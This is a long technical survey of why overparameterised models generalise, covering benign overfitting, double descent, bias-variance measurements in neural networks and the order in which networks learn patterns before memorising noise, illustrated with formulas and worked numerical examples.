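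"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" reports that a linear fit on untrained filters came close to a trained deep network on CIFAR-10. A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels had 46% test error, about the same as the paper's MLPs. Adding 32,000 random convolutional filters before the kernel reduced the error to 17%, and regularisation reduced it to 15%. Inception, with all its layers trained and no regularisation, had 14% error.

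But a small norm is not a reliable sign of good predictions. On MNIST, the wavelets raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390 while halving the error. The two norms are hardly comparable because they belong to different sets of features. Minimising the norm can therefore select a solution for a given set of features, but it can't determine which features to use. Zhang and colleagues called the minimum norm "only a very small piece of the generalization story".

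### What it costs to fit noise

Few MNIST labels are wrong, so these results don't show what happens when a model fits a lot of noise. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, calculated this exactly for one case. The features are independent standard normal variables, and the label is $\langle w^*, x\rangle$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Let the excess error be the expected squared error on new data minus $\sigma^2$. When the model has all the relevant features, the minimum-norm solution has an average excess error of

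$$\begin{cases} \sigma^2\,\dfrac{p}{n-p-1} & \text{if } p \le n-2,\\[2ex] \lVert w^*\rVert^2\Big(1-\dfrac{n}{p}\Big) + \sigma^2\,\dfrac{n}{p-n-1} & \text{if } p \ge n+2, \end{cases}$$

and it is infinite in between. (Breiman and Freedman had derived the upper line in 1983.)

The term with $\lVert w^*\rVert^2$ is squared bias. The solution has to lie in the span of the $n$ training inputs, and a randomly oriented $n$-dimensional subspace of a $p$-dimensional space captures on average a fraction $n/p$ of the squared length of $w^*$, so the solution misses the remaining $1 - n/p$ on average.

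The term with $\sigma^2$ is variance. When $p$ is much larger than $n$, each training input has a squared length of about $p$ and is nearly perpendicular to the others. To fit an error $\varepsilon_i$ in label $i$, the model adds $\varepsilon_i x_i / p$ to its weights. This changes the prediction on example $i$ by $\varepsilon_i$, but on a new input it adds an error with a variance of only $\varepsilon_i^2/p$. Together, the $n$ corrections add a variance of about $\sigma^2 n/p$, which is close to the exact formula. When $p$ is barely above $n$, some combination of the training inputs almost cancels out, and fitting the noise in that combination requires very large weights.

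For $n = 100$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$ the formulas give:

| Features $p$ | Variance | Squared bias, as a share of $\lVert w^*\rVert^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.09 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

The variance rises to a peak at the interpolation threshold and then falls, which is the double descent pattern researchers had already observed in networks. With 1,000 features the model fits all 100 noisy labels, and the noise adds about a tenth as much error as it does with 50. This is largely because the training labels have little effect on the model's predictions for new inputs, so the model also misses 90% of the signal. If $\lVert w^*\rVert^2 = 10$, its excess error is 9.1, hardly better than the 10 from always predicting zero.

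In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019), Hastie, Montanari and colleagues obtained the same curve for large $n$ and $p$ without assuming normal variables. They also showed that in this setting ridge regression (linear regression with weight decay) always predicts better than exact fitting if its penalty is well chosen.

Extra features help only if they add useful information. Belkin and his co-authors consider a case in which 100 features matter equally on average, and a model is fitted to 40 examples using a random selection of those features. With $\lVert w^*\rVert^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.04$, their formula gives a total error of 1.04 with no features and 0.67 with all 100, while every model with between 1 and 40 features does worse than the one with none. The large model does best because nobody knows which features to pick. If instead the squared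 weights fall off as $1/j^2$ and someone can add the features in order of importance, about 14 of them give an error of 0.12.

Hastie and colleagues found a more favourable case, in which every feature is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden variables, so each additional feature helps estimate those variables. For natural settings, the error keeps falling as features are added beyond the threshold, and in very large models the best ridge penalty is zero. The pixels of a photograph, which all depend on a few objects and the lighting, are probably closer to this case than to independent variables.

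### Benign overfitting

In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019), Bartlett, Long and colleagues worked out the general conditions under which the minimum-norm solution can fit noise with almost no loss of prediction accuracy. The inputs need to vary strongly along a few directions, which carry the signal, and weakly along a very large number of others, which absorb the noise.

Suppose a linear model is trained on 100 examples with 5 strong features of variance 1 and 10,000 weak features of variance 0.001, and the true function uses only the strong ones. The weak part of each example has a squared length of about 10 and is nearly perpendicular to the weak part of every other example. If the strong features leave an error of $\varepsilon$ on one example, the model can fit it by adding $\varepsilon/10$ times that example's weak part to its weights. This correction has little effect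 on a new input, whose weak part is also nearly perpendicular to that of the training example. It adds a variance of only $\varepsilon^2/10{,}000$ to the new prediction, so all 100 corrections together add about $0.01\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise.

The model could also fit the signal through the weak features, but then it would predict badly. Choosing the minimum-norm solution mostly prevents this. A weight of 1 on a strong feature has a squared norm of 1 and helps fit all 100 examples at once. Reproducing the same contribution through the weak features takes a separate correction for every example, with a total squared norm of about 10. The mixture with the smallest norm puts 10/11 of the signal on the strong feature, so the signal shrinks by 9%, as it would under a mild ridge penalty.

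For the general statement, let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances of the inputs along uncorrelated directions (the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix). Bartlett and his co-authors define two effective ranks for the directions that remain after the first $k$:

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

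If $N$ equal variances remain, both ranks are $N$. If the remaining variances are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, then $r_k = 2$ and $R_k = 3.2$, because one direction dominates. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k \ge bn$, where $b$ is a constant. This is the point where the strong directions end and the weak ones begin. As long as $k^*$ is below a certain fraction of $n$, the average excess error due to noise is, up to constant factors,

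$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right).$$

The ratio $k^*/n$ is the usual price of estimating $k^*$ parameters from $n$ noisy examples, and $n/R_{k^*}$ is the absorbed noise that leaks into new predictions. If $k^*$ is too large, the noise costs at least a constant multiple of $\sigma^2$. The signal must also survive, which requires $r_0$ to be small compared with $n$. With the largest variance held at 1, overfitting is therefore benign if

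$$\frac{r_0}{n} \to 0, \qquad \frac{k^*}{n} \to 0, \qquad \frac{n}{R_{k^*}} \to 0$$

as $n$ grows. In the example the three ratios are 0.15, 0.05 and 0.01.

These conditions are hard to meet together, because the weak directions must be numerous but their total variance must stay small. If the inputs have infinitely many features and a fixed distribution, with variances of the form $k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$, overfitting is benign only for $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta > 1$. Overfitting is benign for a much wider range of variances if the number of features is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. This requirement fits image recognition poorly, because the number of pixels in a picture usually stays the same as the dataset grows. Bartlett and his co-authors also caution that their theorem does not directly cover neural networks, even very wide ones that behave almost linearly,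 because it assumes independent components that such networks lack.

Whether overfitting is benign also depends on which norm the solution minimises. Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter, can favour the solution whose largest weight is smallest, instead of the one with the smallest sum of squares. In *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) proved that minimising the largest weight also allows benign overfitting under similar conditions. Minimising the sum of absolute weights does not always allow it. For inputs made of random signs, they found that the excess error can grow like $\log n$.

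### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, asked what happens when the task stays fixed and only the dataset grows. They classified methods by the error they approach in the limit:

| Type | Regression | Classification into $K$ equal classes |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | the lowest possible error | the lowest possible error |
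| Tempered | higher, but finite | higher, but better than guessing |
| Catastrophic | infinite | $1 - 1/K$, the same as guessing |

A polynomial with just enough terms to pass through every point overfits catastrophically, while predicting with the single nearest neighbour gives tempered overfitting. If a fifth of the labels in a two-class problem are flipped at random, a new input's nearest neighbour has a flipped label a fifth of the time, so 20% of predictions are wrong however much data there is. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) gives a classical bound on the nearest-neighbour error, which is at most twice the lowest possible error as the amount of data grows without bound. It also gives an example of benign overfitting with a fixed number of features $d$, a method that averages all the training labels, weighting each by $1/\text{distance}^d$. The weight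 becomes infinite at a training point, so the fit is exact, but the spike around the point is narrow enough to do little harm.

Kernel regression can show all three behaviours. Mallinar and colleagues calculated that if the kernel's eigenvalues fall off as $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, the error of an exact fit approaches $\alpha\sigma^2$, so the excess is $(\alpha - 1)\sigma^2$. For the Laplace kernel, and for the kernel that describes infinitely wide ReLU networks, $\alpha = (d+1)/d$ on $d$-dimensional data. The excess is then $\sigma^2/d$, which is tempered but shrinks as the dimension rises. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall faster than any power, which makes exact fitting catastrophic, but with any fixed ridge penalty the fit is benign. The calculation relies on non-rigorous approximations from statistical physics, although simulations agreed with it closely. The classification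 concerns the limit of infinite data, so it is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' respectable result with a Gaussian kernel. The simulations also showed that more input dimensions delayed the blow-up in error.

Real networks turned out to be tempered. Mallinar and his co-authors trained a large convolutional network (a Wide ResNet) to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, flipping various shares of the training labels and training until the network fitted every label. Its error on clean test pictures rose with the share of flipped labels, and more training data did not remove this effect. In their classification experiments, the test error approached roughly the share of flipped labels, as it does for the nearest-neighbour method. Nakkiran and Bansal's experiment with mislabelled cats showed the same pattern within a single class. Even when every true label was the same and the inputs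 were random points on a sphere in ten dimensions, a small network that fitted a few flipped labels failed to learn the constant answer. Networks whose training was stopped early came close to being benign.

A theory of networks therefore has to explain why fitting noise harms them in proportion to the amount of noise. If the proportion is about one to one, 1% wrong labels would lower a network's accuracy by about one percentage point, which is easy to overlook on a benchmark. The datasets were of moderate size, and Mallinar and his co-authors leave open whether networks overfit benignly on some other tasks.

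*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) restates the distinction between benign and tempered overfitting in terms of information. Any model that fits every label stores all the noise. If 10% of the labels in a two-class problem are flipped, the stored noise is about 0.47 bits per example for both kinds of overfitting. None of this noise affects predictions on new inputs in the benign case, but a fixed fraction does in the tempered case.

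### What researchers have proved for two-layer networks

Most proofs for networks that are not linear in their weights concern networks with one hidden layer. *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2022) shows that gradient descent can train such a network to fit data with a constant fraction of corrupted labels and still reach the best possible test error. The proof assumes that the data come from two well-separated classes and that the inputs have far more dimensions than there are training examples.

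Early results of this kind required the number of input dimensions to be at least on the order of $n^2\log n$ for $n$ examples. *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (2024) reduced this to the order of $n$ for one type of network, when a linear rule can separate the training data. Ignoring constant factors, the older condition would require about 27 billion numbers per picture for the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10, and the newer one would require about 50,000. A cropped picture has 2,352. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all the work on benign overfitting in networks is similarly limited to high-dimensional data.

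Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that the effect of overfitting depends strongly on the input dimension. In their task the true label is always $+1$, and each training label is flipped with probability $q$. With one-dimensional inputs, overfitting is tempered. Wherever five neighbouring points all have flipped labels, the network must give the wrong answer on an interval between two of them. Such runs make up a fraction of about $q^5$ of the data, which gives a lower bound on the error of that order. The upper bound is of order $\sqrt q$, but under a stronger assumption about where training ends, the error is proportional to $q$. When the dimension is a large enough power of the number of examples, overfitting is benign. The network's width mostly made no difference once it could fit the data, but leaving out the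 hidden units' thresholds did, and could even make overfitting catastrophic.

Benign overfitting can still occur in low dimension. Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, proved this for ordinary ReLU units in any fixed dimension of at least two, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere. Their proof uses a special initialisation. A small share of the hidden units respond to broad regions and learn the smooth trend, much as ridge regression would. Each of the others responds only to a tiny patch of the sphere, so it can correct the prediction at no more than one training point. The trained network is a smooth function with a narrow spike at each noisy label. A network trained by gradient descent can therefore fit noise harmlessly without a huge number of input dimensions, but nobody initialises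 networks this way in practice, and the patches have to shrink as the dataset grows.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) gives a result for deeper networks that does not involve gradient descent. It considers a ReLU network of any depth whose weights are drawn at random from all those that fit the data, and assumes that a smaller network could represent the true function. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels is corrupted, the network's error on new inputs is at most of order $W\epsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $W$ is its width. This is a tempered guarantee, and for a network 1,000 units wide it is informative only if fewer than about one label in 1,000 is wrong.

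## Do bias and variance still trade off as networks grow?

Test error combines bias and variance, so it can't show by itself whether the two still trade off. If a larger network predicts better, its variance may have fallen, or may have risen by less than its bias fell. To measure them separately, we have to train the same network on many different training sets, as Geman and his co-authors did in 1992. Neal, Mittal and colleagues knew of no published measurements of this kind on neural networks since then, so they made some in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018).

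### Measuring bias and variance directly

Neal and his co-authors tested networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), without weight decay, dropout or data augmentation. For each width, they drew 50 training sets from the original one by sampling with replacement, trained a network on each, and compared the predictions on test pictures. Both bias and variance fell as the networks grew wider. The same happened with only 100 training digits when they tuned the step size separately for each width, but with one step size for all widths, the bias did not fall steadily.

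Predictions vary for two reasons: the training set $S$ differs, and so does the randomness of training $O$, such as the starting weights. The total variance of a prediction $h$ is the sum of the two effects:

$$\mathrm{Var}(h) = \mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{Var}_O(h \mid S)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_S\big(\mathbb{E}_O[h \mid S]\big).$$

Say that one training set leads to predictions of 4 and 6 from two random starts, and another leads to 7 and 9. Each pair has a variance of 1 around its own average. The averages, 5 and 8, have a variance of 2.25, so the total variance is 3.25.

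Neal and colleagues estimated bias and variance from 100 networks per width. Once the networks were overparameterised, the variance due to training shrank with width, while the variance due to the choice of training set, which is the kind the classical argument is about, rose slowly and levelled off. Total variance therefore fell because training became more repeatable.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, measured a more modern network, the 34-layer convolutional ResNet34. They varied its width from 2 to 64, where 16 is standard. They split the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 into random halves and trained one network on each half. If the two networks output the lists of class probabilities $f_1$ and $f_2$ for a test picture, the variance estimate is

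$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f_1 - f_2\rVert^2.$$

This estimate is right on average, because the squared difference between two independent draws is on average twice their variance. Yang and his co-authors averaged the estimate over the test images and three random splits, then subtracted the result from the mean squared error to get the squared bias.

Suppose that a picture shows a cat, and the networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, with the remainder on "dog". The variance estimate is 0.16. The squared errors are 0.02 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.26, which leaves 0.10 for the squared bias. (The squared error of the networks' average prediction is 0.18, which would overstate the bias, because an average of only two networks still contains half the variance.)

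The bias fell with width, while the variance rose and then fell. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with other architectures, datasets and loss functions, and they note that it also appears in Neal's graphs. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) measured two other families of convolutional networks and found that variance peaked when the networks were slightly too narrow to fit their training set.

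Adding a falling curve to a hump-shaped one can give test error three shapes:

- If the bias is much larger than the variance, test error falls steadily. This was the usual result.
- If the variance dominates, test error rises and then falls, as it did in an experiment with 10,000 pictures and a different loss function.
- If the bias dominates in small networks but the hump in variance is high enough to outweigh its decline later, test error falls, rises and falls again. Yang and his co-authors produced this shape by replacing some of the training labels with random ones, which raised the variance.

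They also derived the hump exactly for a simple linear network with $d$ inputs and $p$ hidden units, whose first layer is random and stays fixed. There is no label noise, almost no weight decay, and far more examples than inputs. With $\gamma = p/d \le 1$ and a signal of variance 1, their formulas reduce to a squared bias of $(1-\gamma)^2$ and a variance of $\gamma(1-\gamma)$.

| $\gamma$ | Squared bias | Variance | Total error |
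|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hidden layer passes on only a random $p$-dimensional part of the input. Very narrow networks make similar predictions because they capture almost none of the signal, and networks with $p = d$ do so because they capture all of it. In between, each network captures a different part, so their predictions differ. Because data is plentiful, all the variance here comes from the random first layer. This fits Neal's finding that the variance due to training is the part that shrinks in wide networks.

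Increasing depth had a different effect from increasing width. When Yang and his co-authors compared versions with 18, 34 and 50 layers, the deeper networks mostly had lower bias but slightly higher variance. This is a classical tradeoff, although variance rose by only about 0.01 and total error usually fell.

### The peak at the interpolation threshold

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) named the third shape "double descent" and argued that it is common to many kinds of model. Their clearest example is linear regression on random features of 10,000 MNIST digits. Each feature is a wave with a random direction and frequency in the space of images, and training adjusts only the coefficients. When many solutions fit the training data exactly, they chose the one whose coefficients had the smallest norm.

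With few features, test error followed the classical U-shaped curve. It peaked at 10,000 features, one per training image, where the classifier had no predictive ability. With more features, test error fell below the smaller models' lowest error, and it was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features.

The norm of the coefficients also peaked at 10,000 features and then declined. Once a model can fit the data exactly, another feature cannot raise the minimum norm, because the old solution still fits if the new feature gets a weight of zero. For instance, if the only training example has label 5 and a single feature with the value 2, the weight must be 2.5, with a squared norm of 6.25. A second feature with the value 1 lowers the smallest squared norm to 5, and a third with the value 2 lowers it to about 2.8. Belkin and colleagues show this effect by fitting ten points with random ReLU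 features. With 40 features, the coefficients have a rescaled norm of 695 and the curve swings widely between the points. With 4,000 features, the norm is 159 and the curve is much smoother.

Sa-Couto, Ramos and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning*, tested whether double descent depends on the solution having a small norm. Using random features of 3,000 digits, they replaced the solution closest to zero with the one closest to a random point at distance $R$ from zero. At $R = 0$ they saw double descent. As $R$ grew, the larger models predicted worse, although they fitted the training data just as well. Extra parameters therefore helped only when combined with a preference for small weights.

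The peak had been reported decades before 2019. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to Vallet and co-workers, who in 1989 trained minimum-norm classifiers on artificial data and varied the number of examples. Opper and co-workers gave a first theoretical account in 1990, and in 2000 Duin published curves for real data that look much like Belkin's. Some of these early researchers also found that support vector machines, which choose the boundary with the widest margin, show no peak. Belkin and his co-authors suggest that others had missed the peak because statisticians usually worked with a small fixed set of features or added regularisation, and because people who train neural networks tend to stop training early.

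Belkin's group had weaker evidence from neural networks. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits, and test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden units. They took the threshold to be the number of examples times the number of outputs. Below it, they started each network from the trained weights of the next smaller one, and above it they used random starting weights. Sa-Couto and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that error dropped wherever they switched to random starting weights. When they never switched, there was no second descent. This is a serious objection to that curve, but it matters less for double descent in general, because Belkin's group also saw double descent with random starting weights throughout, though with more scatter, and later experiments on deep networks did not reuse weights.

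The rule for locating the threshold doesn't extend well to other cases either. It implies that fitting ImageNet could take around a billion parameters, but Zhang and colleagues had assigned ImageNet's labels at random and fitted 95% of them with far fewer.

### Training time, sample size and label noise

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, replaced the parameter count with a measure of what a whole training procedure $T$ can fit. Its effective model complexity is the largest number of examples on which it reaches a training error of nearly zero, on average over training sets:

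$$\mathrm{EMC}(T) = \max\{n : \mathbb{E}_S[\text{training error of } T(S)] \le \varepsilon\}.$$

They set $\varepsilon = 0.1$. They hypothesise that raising this complexity reduces test error when the complexity is well below or well above the actual number of examples, and may increase test error when the two are close. They don't define "well below" and "well above", so the hypothesis is hard to refute near the threshold, but it predicts that the peak will move if anything changes how much a network can fit. Adding label noise, data augmentation or more examples moved the peak towards larger networks, as predicted.

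Longer training also raises a network's complexity. With 20% label noise on CIFAR-10, the test error of a large ResNet18 fell, rose as the network came close to fitting the training set, and then fell again. A medium-sized network that could only just fit the data followed the classical U-shaped curve and did best when training stopped early. Other researchers attribute the peak in the large network's test error to features that networks learn at different speeds. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) lists several such proposals, including one in which using different learning rates for different layers reduces the effect.

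Adding training data can also increase test error. Nakkiran and his co-authors trained translation models on 4,000 and on 18,000 German–English sentence pairs. For some model sizes, the larger dataset gave a higher test loss because the extra data moved the threshold up to those sizes. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies the same effect in a linear model. With 100 independent features and both the signal and the noise of variance 1, the exact risk formula gives an excess error of 1.5 for 50 examples and 10.1 for 90.

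The peak was strongest with noisy labels. On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, test error levelled off near the threshold, and a peak appeared only as noise increased. But Nakkiran and colleagues also found peaks without added noise, on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of pictures in 100 classes) and in translation. They think the cause is a mismatch between the model and the data. Labels from a fixed rule too complicated for the network to learn would not be random, but the network would still have to treat them as exceptions, as it does random labels. At the threshold, essentially one setting of the weights fits all the training data, and fitting the exceptions ruins its predictions elsewhere. In a larger network, many settings fit the data.

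### Making the peak disappear

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that a well-chosen ridge penalty removes the peak in linear regression with $p$ independent normal features of equal variance. The best penalty is $\lambda = p\sigma^2/\lVert w^*\rVert^2$, and with it the average excess error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{\sigma^2}{s_i^2 + \lambda}\right],$$

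where the singular values $s_i$ measure how strongly the training inputs vary along $p$ perpendicular directions. If $\lambda$ were zero, a direction in which the inputs hardly vary would make its term enormous, and near the threshold there is usually such a direction. The penalty limits each term to $\sigma^2/\lambda$, so the total never exceeds $\lVert w^*\rVert^2$, the error from always predicting zero. An additional example cannot lower any singular value, so it cannot increase the error either. They proved a similar result for growing models, and in experiments a tuned penalty also removed the peak from convolutional networks. It is not a universal cure, since they constructed a dataset, with noise that depends on the input, on which more examples hurt even with the best penalty.

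If the peak consists of variance, averaging over many networks should also reduce it. Cheng and Spiegel tested this in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026), using five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They compared ordinary SGD with an approximation to Bayesian prediction, which averages the class probabilities from many plausible settings of the weights. They found these settings by running eight copies of SGD with added random noise and a mild preference for small weights. With 20% label noise, single networks showed the usual peak in test loss, but the average showed no pronounced peak.

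They then made all the labels random, so that the best possible prediction is 10% for every class, with a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.303$. Near the peak, single networks had an average loss of 8.659, equivalent to giving the correct label a probability of about 1 in 5,800. The Bayesian average had a loss of 2.303, because the networks made different confident errors and averaging cancelled them out.

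The Bayesian runs also included noise and a preference for small weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. Averaging plain SGD networks is a cleaner test, but the results were mixed. With 20% label noise, the rise in test error between two widths near the peak disappeared once Cheng and Spiegel averaged at least 32 networks. With random labels, some of the rise in loss remained after averaging 16.

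Few people will see the peak in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that double descent has little practical relevance, because common regularisation suppresses it and it generally does not appear when researchers scale up language models or image transformers. This is consistent with Nakkiran's account, in which a model that never comes close to fitting its training set stays below the threshold. Early stopping also suppressed the peak in most of his group's experiments, with an exception on CIFAR-100.

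### Counting effective parameters

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, object that double descent plots outside deep learning mix two kinds of complexity on one axis. Belkin's experiment with decision trees, the plainest case, first adds leaves to a single tree until it can grow no further, then adds more trees and averages their predictions. Test error is U-shaped or levels off as leaves are added, and falls throughout as trees are added. The second descent starts where the experimenter switches from adding leaves to adding trees, and Curth and her co-authors could move or remove the peak by switching earlier. They found the same result with boosting, which adds small trees one after another to correct the remaining errors.

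The switch is less obvious in linear regression. They show that the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to a two-step procedure. The first step combines all the features into $n$ new ones, the principal components of the inputs, without using the labels. The second step fits $n$ coefficients to these by ordinary least squares. Up to the threshold, each extra feature adds a coefficient to fit. Past the threshold, the number of coefficients stays at $n$, and extra features only improve the components.

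To put all these models on one scale, Curth and colleagues use the fact that each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, $\hat f(x) = \sum_i s_i(x)\,y_i$. They define the effective number of parameters on a set of $m$ inputs as

$$p_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert s(x_j)\rVert^2.$$

Averaging the $k$ nearest neighbours gives each a weight of $1/k$, so the effective number of parameters is $p_{\text{eff}} = n/k$. A linear model that interpolates always has $p_{\text{eff}} = n$ on its own training inputs, because each prediction copies one label. On new inputs, the number can be much higher or lower. For 100 examples with independent features, the exact variance formula implies about 1,100 effective parameters for a model with 110 features, but only 11 for one with 1,000. When Curth and her co-authors plotted test error against the effective number of parameters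 on new inputs, the double descent curve folded back into a U-shape.

For trees and boosting the objection seems right. For regression it is more of a reinterpretation, since adding features one at a time and fitting by minimum norm still produces the peak. The effective count is also closely related to variance. If the weights $s_i(x)$ do not depend on the labels, label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ gives the prediction a variance of exactly $\sigma^2\lVert s(x)\rVert^2$. The new horizontal axis therefore largely measures one component of the error on the vertical axis, and we can compute the effective count only after fitting the model.

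Curth and her co-authors deliberately left out deep networks. In *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) extended the count of effective parameters to neural networks by treating each small training step as linear. With squared error, each step then changes the predictions by a weighted sum of the training labels, and adding up the steps gives the weights $s_i(x)$. They trained networks with one hidden layer to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. As width increased, the effective number of parameters kept growing on the training images, but on the test images it fell past the interpolation threshold.

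This is good evidence that the wider networks computed simpler functions on new pictures, but these networks were shallow, with a single output. The approximation needs small steps, and the method requires a gradient for every training and test example at every step, which Jeffares and colleagues expect to be impractical for very large networks. The weights $s_i(x)$ also depend on the labels, because the labels affect the course of training, so their link to variance is no longer exact. Nobody has yet used this method to show that the U-shape returns for large deep networks.

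Both sides of this dispute accept the decomposition into bias and variance, which is an identity. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) derives both the classical tradeoff and double descent from one such decomposition, for networks that stay close to linear during training. Exactly solvable linear models and measurements on wide networks both show that variance need not rise with the number of parameters.

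## Do networks learn patterns before they memorise?

Bias and variance describe trained networks. Another explanation of generalisation concerns the order in which a network fits its examples during training. If it fits patterns shared by many examples before the peculiarities of single ones, it may memorise little on real data, because the shared patterns already account for most of the labels.

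### How training on real data differs from training on noise

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared networks trained on real data with networks trained on noise, either real pictures with random labels or random pixels in place of the pictures. They trained a fully connected network for one epoch (a single pass through the data) from each of 100 random starting points, and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, the network got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With random pixels, the counts varied across examples about as much as they would if every example had the same chance of being classified correctly. Random labels on real pictures gave somewhat more variation, so the network probably made some use of shared patterns even there.

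They also calculated how much a small change to one example would affect the loss later in training. With real digits, only a few examples had a large effect. With random data, nearly every example did, as one would expect if the network had to store each one separately.

Larger datasets took more epochs to fit, and the increase was much steeper when part of the data was noise. A new real example often repeats a pattern the network already has, but a new noise example is always extra work. This seems to conflict with Attri and Guth's finding that random labels took *fewer* epochs as the dataset grew. The two experiments used different networks and different targets (100% and 95% training accuracy), and spare capacity probably matters too. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on random labels.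 The number of epochs needed was roughly

$$12\,e^{11f},$$

where $f$ is the share of the network's storage capacity that the labels take up. That is about 15 epochs at $f = 0.02$, 37 at $f = 0.1$ and 1,000 at $f = 0.4$. More data hardly slows a network with plenty of room, but it slows a nearly full one a great deal.

To see whether the learned functions become more complicated during training, Arpit and his co-authors measured how many inputs lie close to a decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. An input $x$ is a critical sample if some $\hat x$ with

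$$\lVert \hat x - x\rVert_\infty \le r$$

receives a different label, meaning that no pixel has to change by more than $r$. The critical sample ratio is the share of such inputs in a dataset. On validation pictures it rose during training and then levelled off, and it was much higher for networks trained on noise.

The clearest evidence that networks learn real patterns before they memorise wrong labels came from datasets with 20% to 80% random labels. Validation accuracy peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell while training accuracy and the critical sample ratio kept rising.

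Dropout made this difference larger. Arpit and colleagues varied the strength of several regularisers and found that dropout was the best at preventing networks from fitting random labels without lowering their accuracy on real ones, especially when combined with training on inputs altered to cause mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that dropout did not stop memorisation on ImageNet, but the two results are compatible because Arpit's group tried much stronger settings and concluded mainly that dropout affects the speed of memorisation.

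### Why strong patterns come first

In a linear model we can calculate the order exactly. Suppose that gradient descent minimises half the mean squared error on $n$ examples, using all of them at every step, and that $\hat w$ fits the data exactly. Then

$$w_{\text{new}} - \hat w = \Big(I - \frac{\eta}{n}X^\top X\Big)(w - \hat w).$$

Along an eigenvector of $X^\top X/n$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each step multiplies the remaining error by $1 - \eta\lambda$, so after $t$ steps a fraction $(1-\eta\lambda)^t$ is left. The eigenvalue is the mean square of the training inputs along that direction, so it is large for a feature that is strong in many examples and small for one that barely varies.

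Take two training examples, $x = (1, 0.1)$ with label 1.5 and $x = (1, -0.1)$ with label 0.5. The true label is 1 in both cases, and the rest is noise. The examples share the first feature, and only the weak second feature tells them apart. To fit both labels exactly the model needs $w = (1, 5)$, whereas the true rule is $w = (1, 0)$. The eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01. With a step size of 0.5, each step halves the error along the first direction but removes only 0.5% of the error along the second. Starting from zero, training goes as follows. (The last column leaves out label noise and assumes new inputs of the same two kinds.)

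| Steps | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Training error | Error on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.0006 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.97 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 4.97 | 0.00001 | 0.25 |

After ten steps, the model has learned the shared pattern almost perfectly and has hardly begun to fit the noise. The remaining 990 steps reduce the training error but make the predictions worse.

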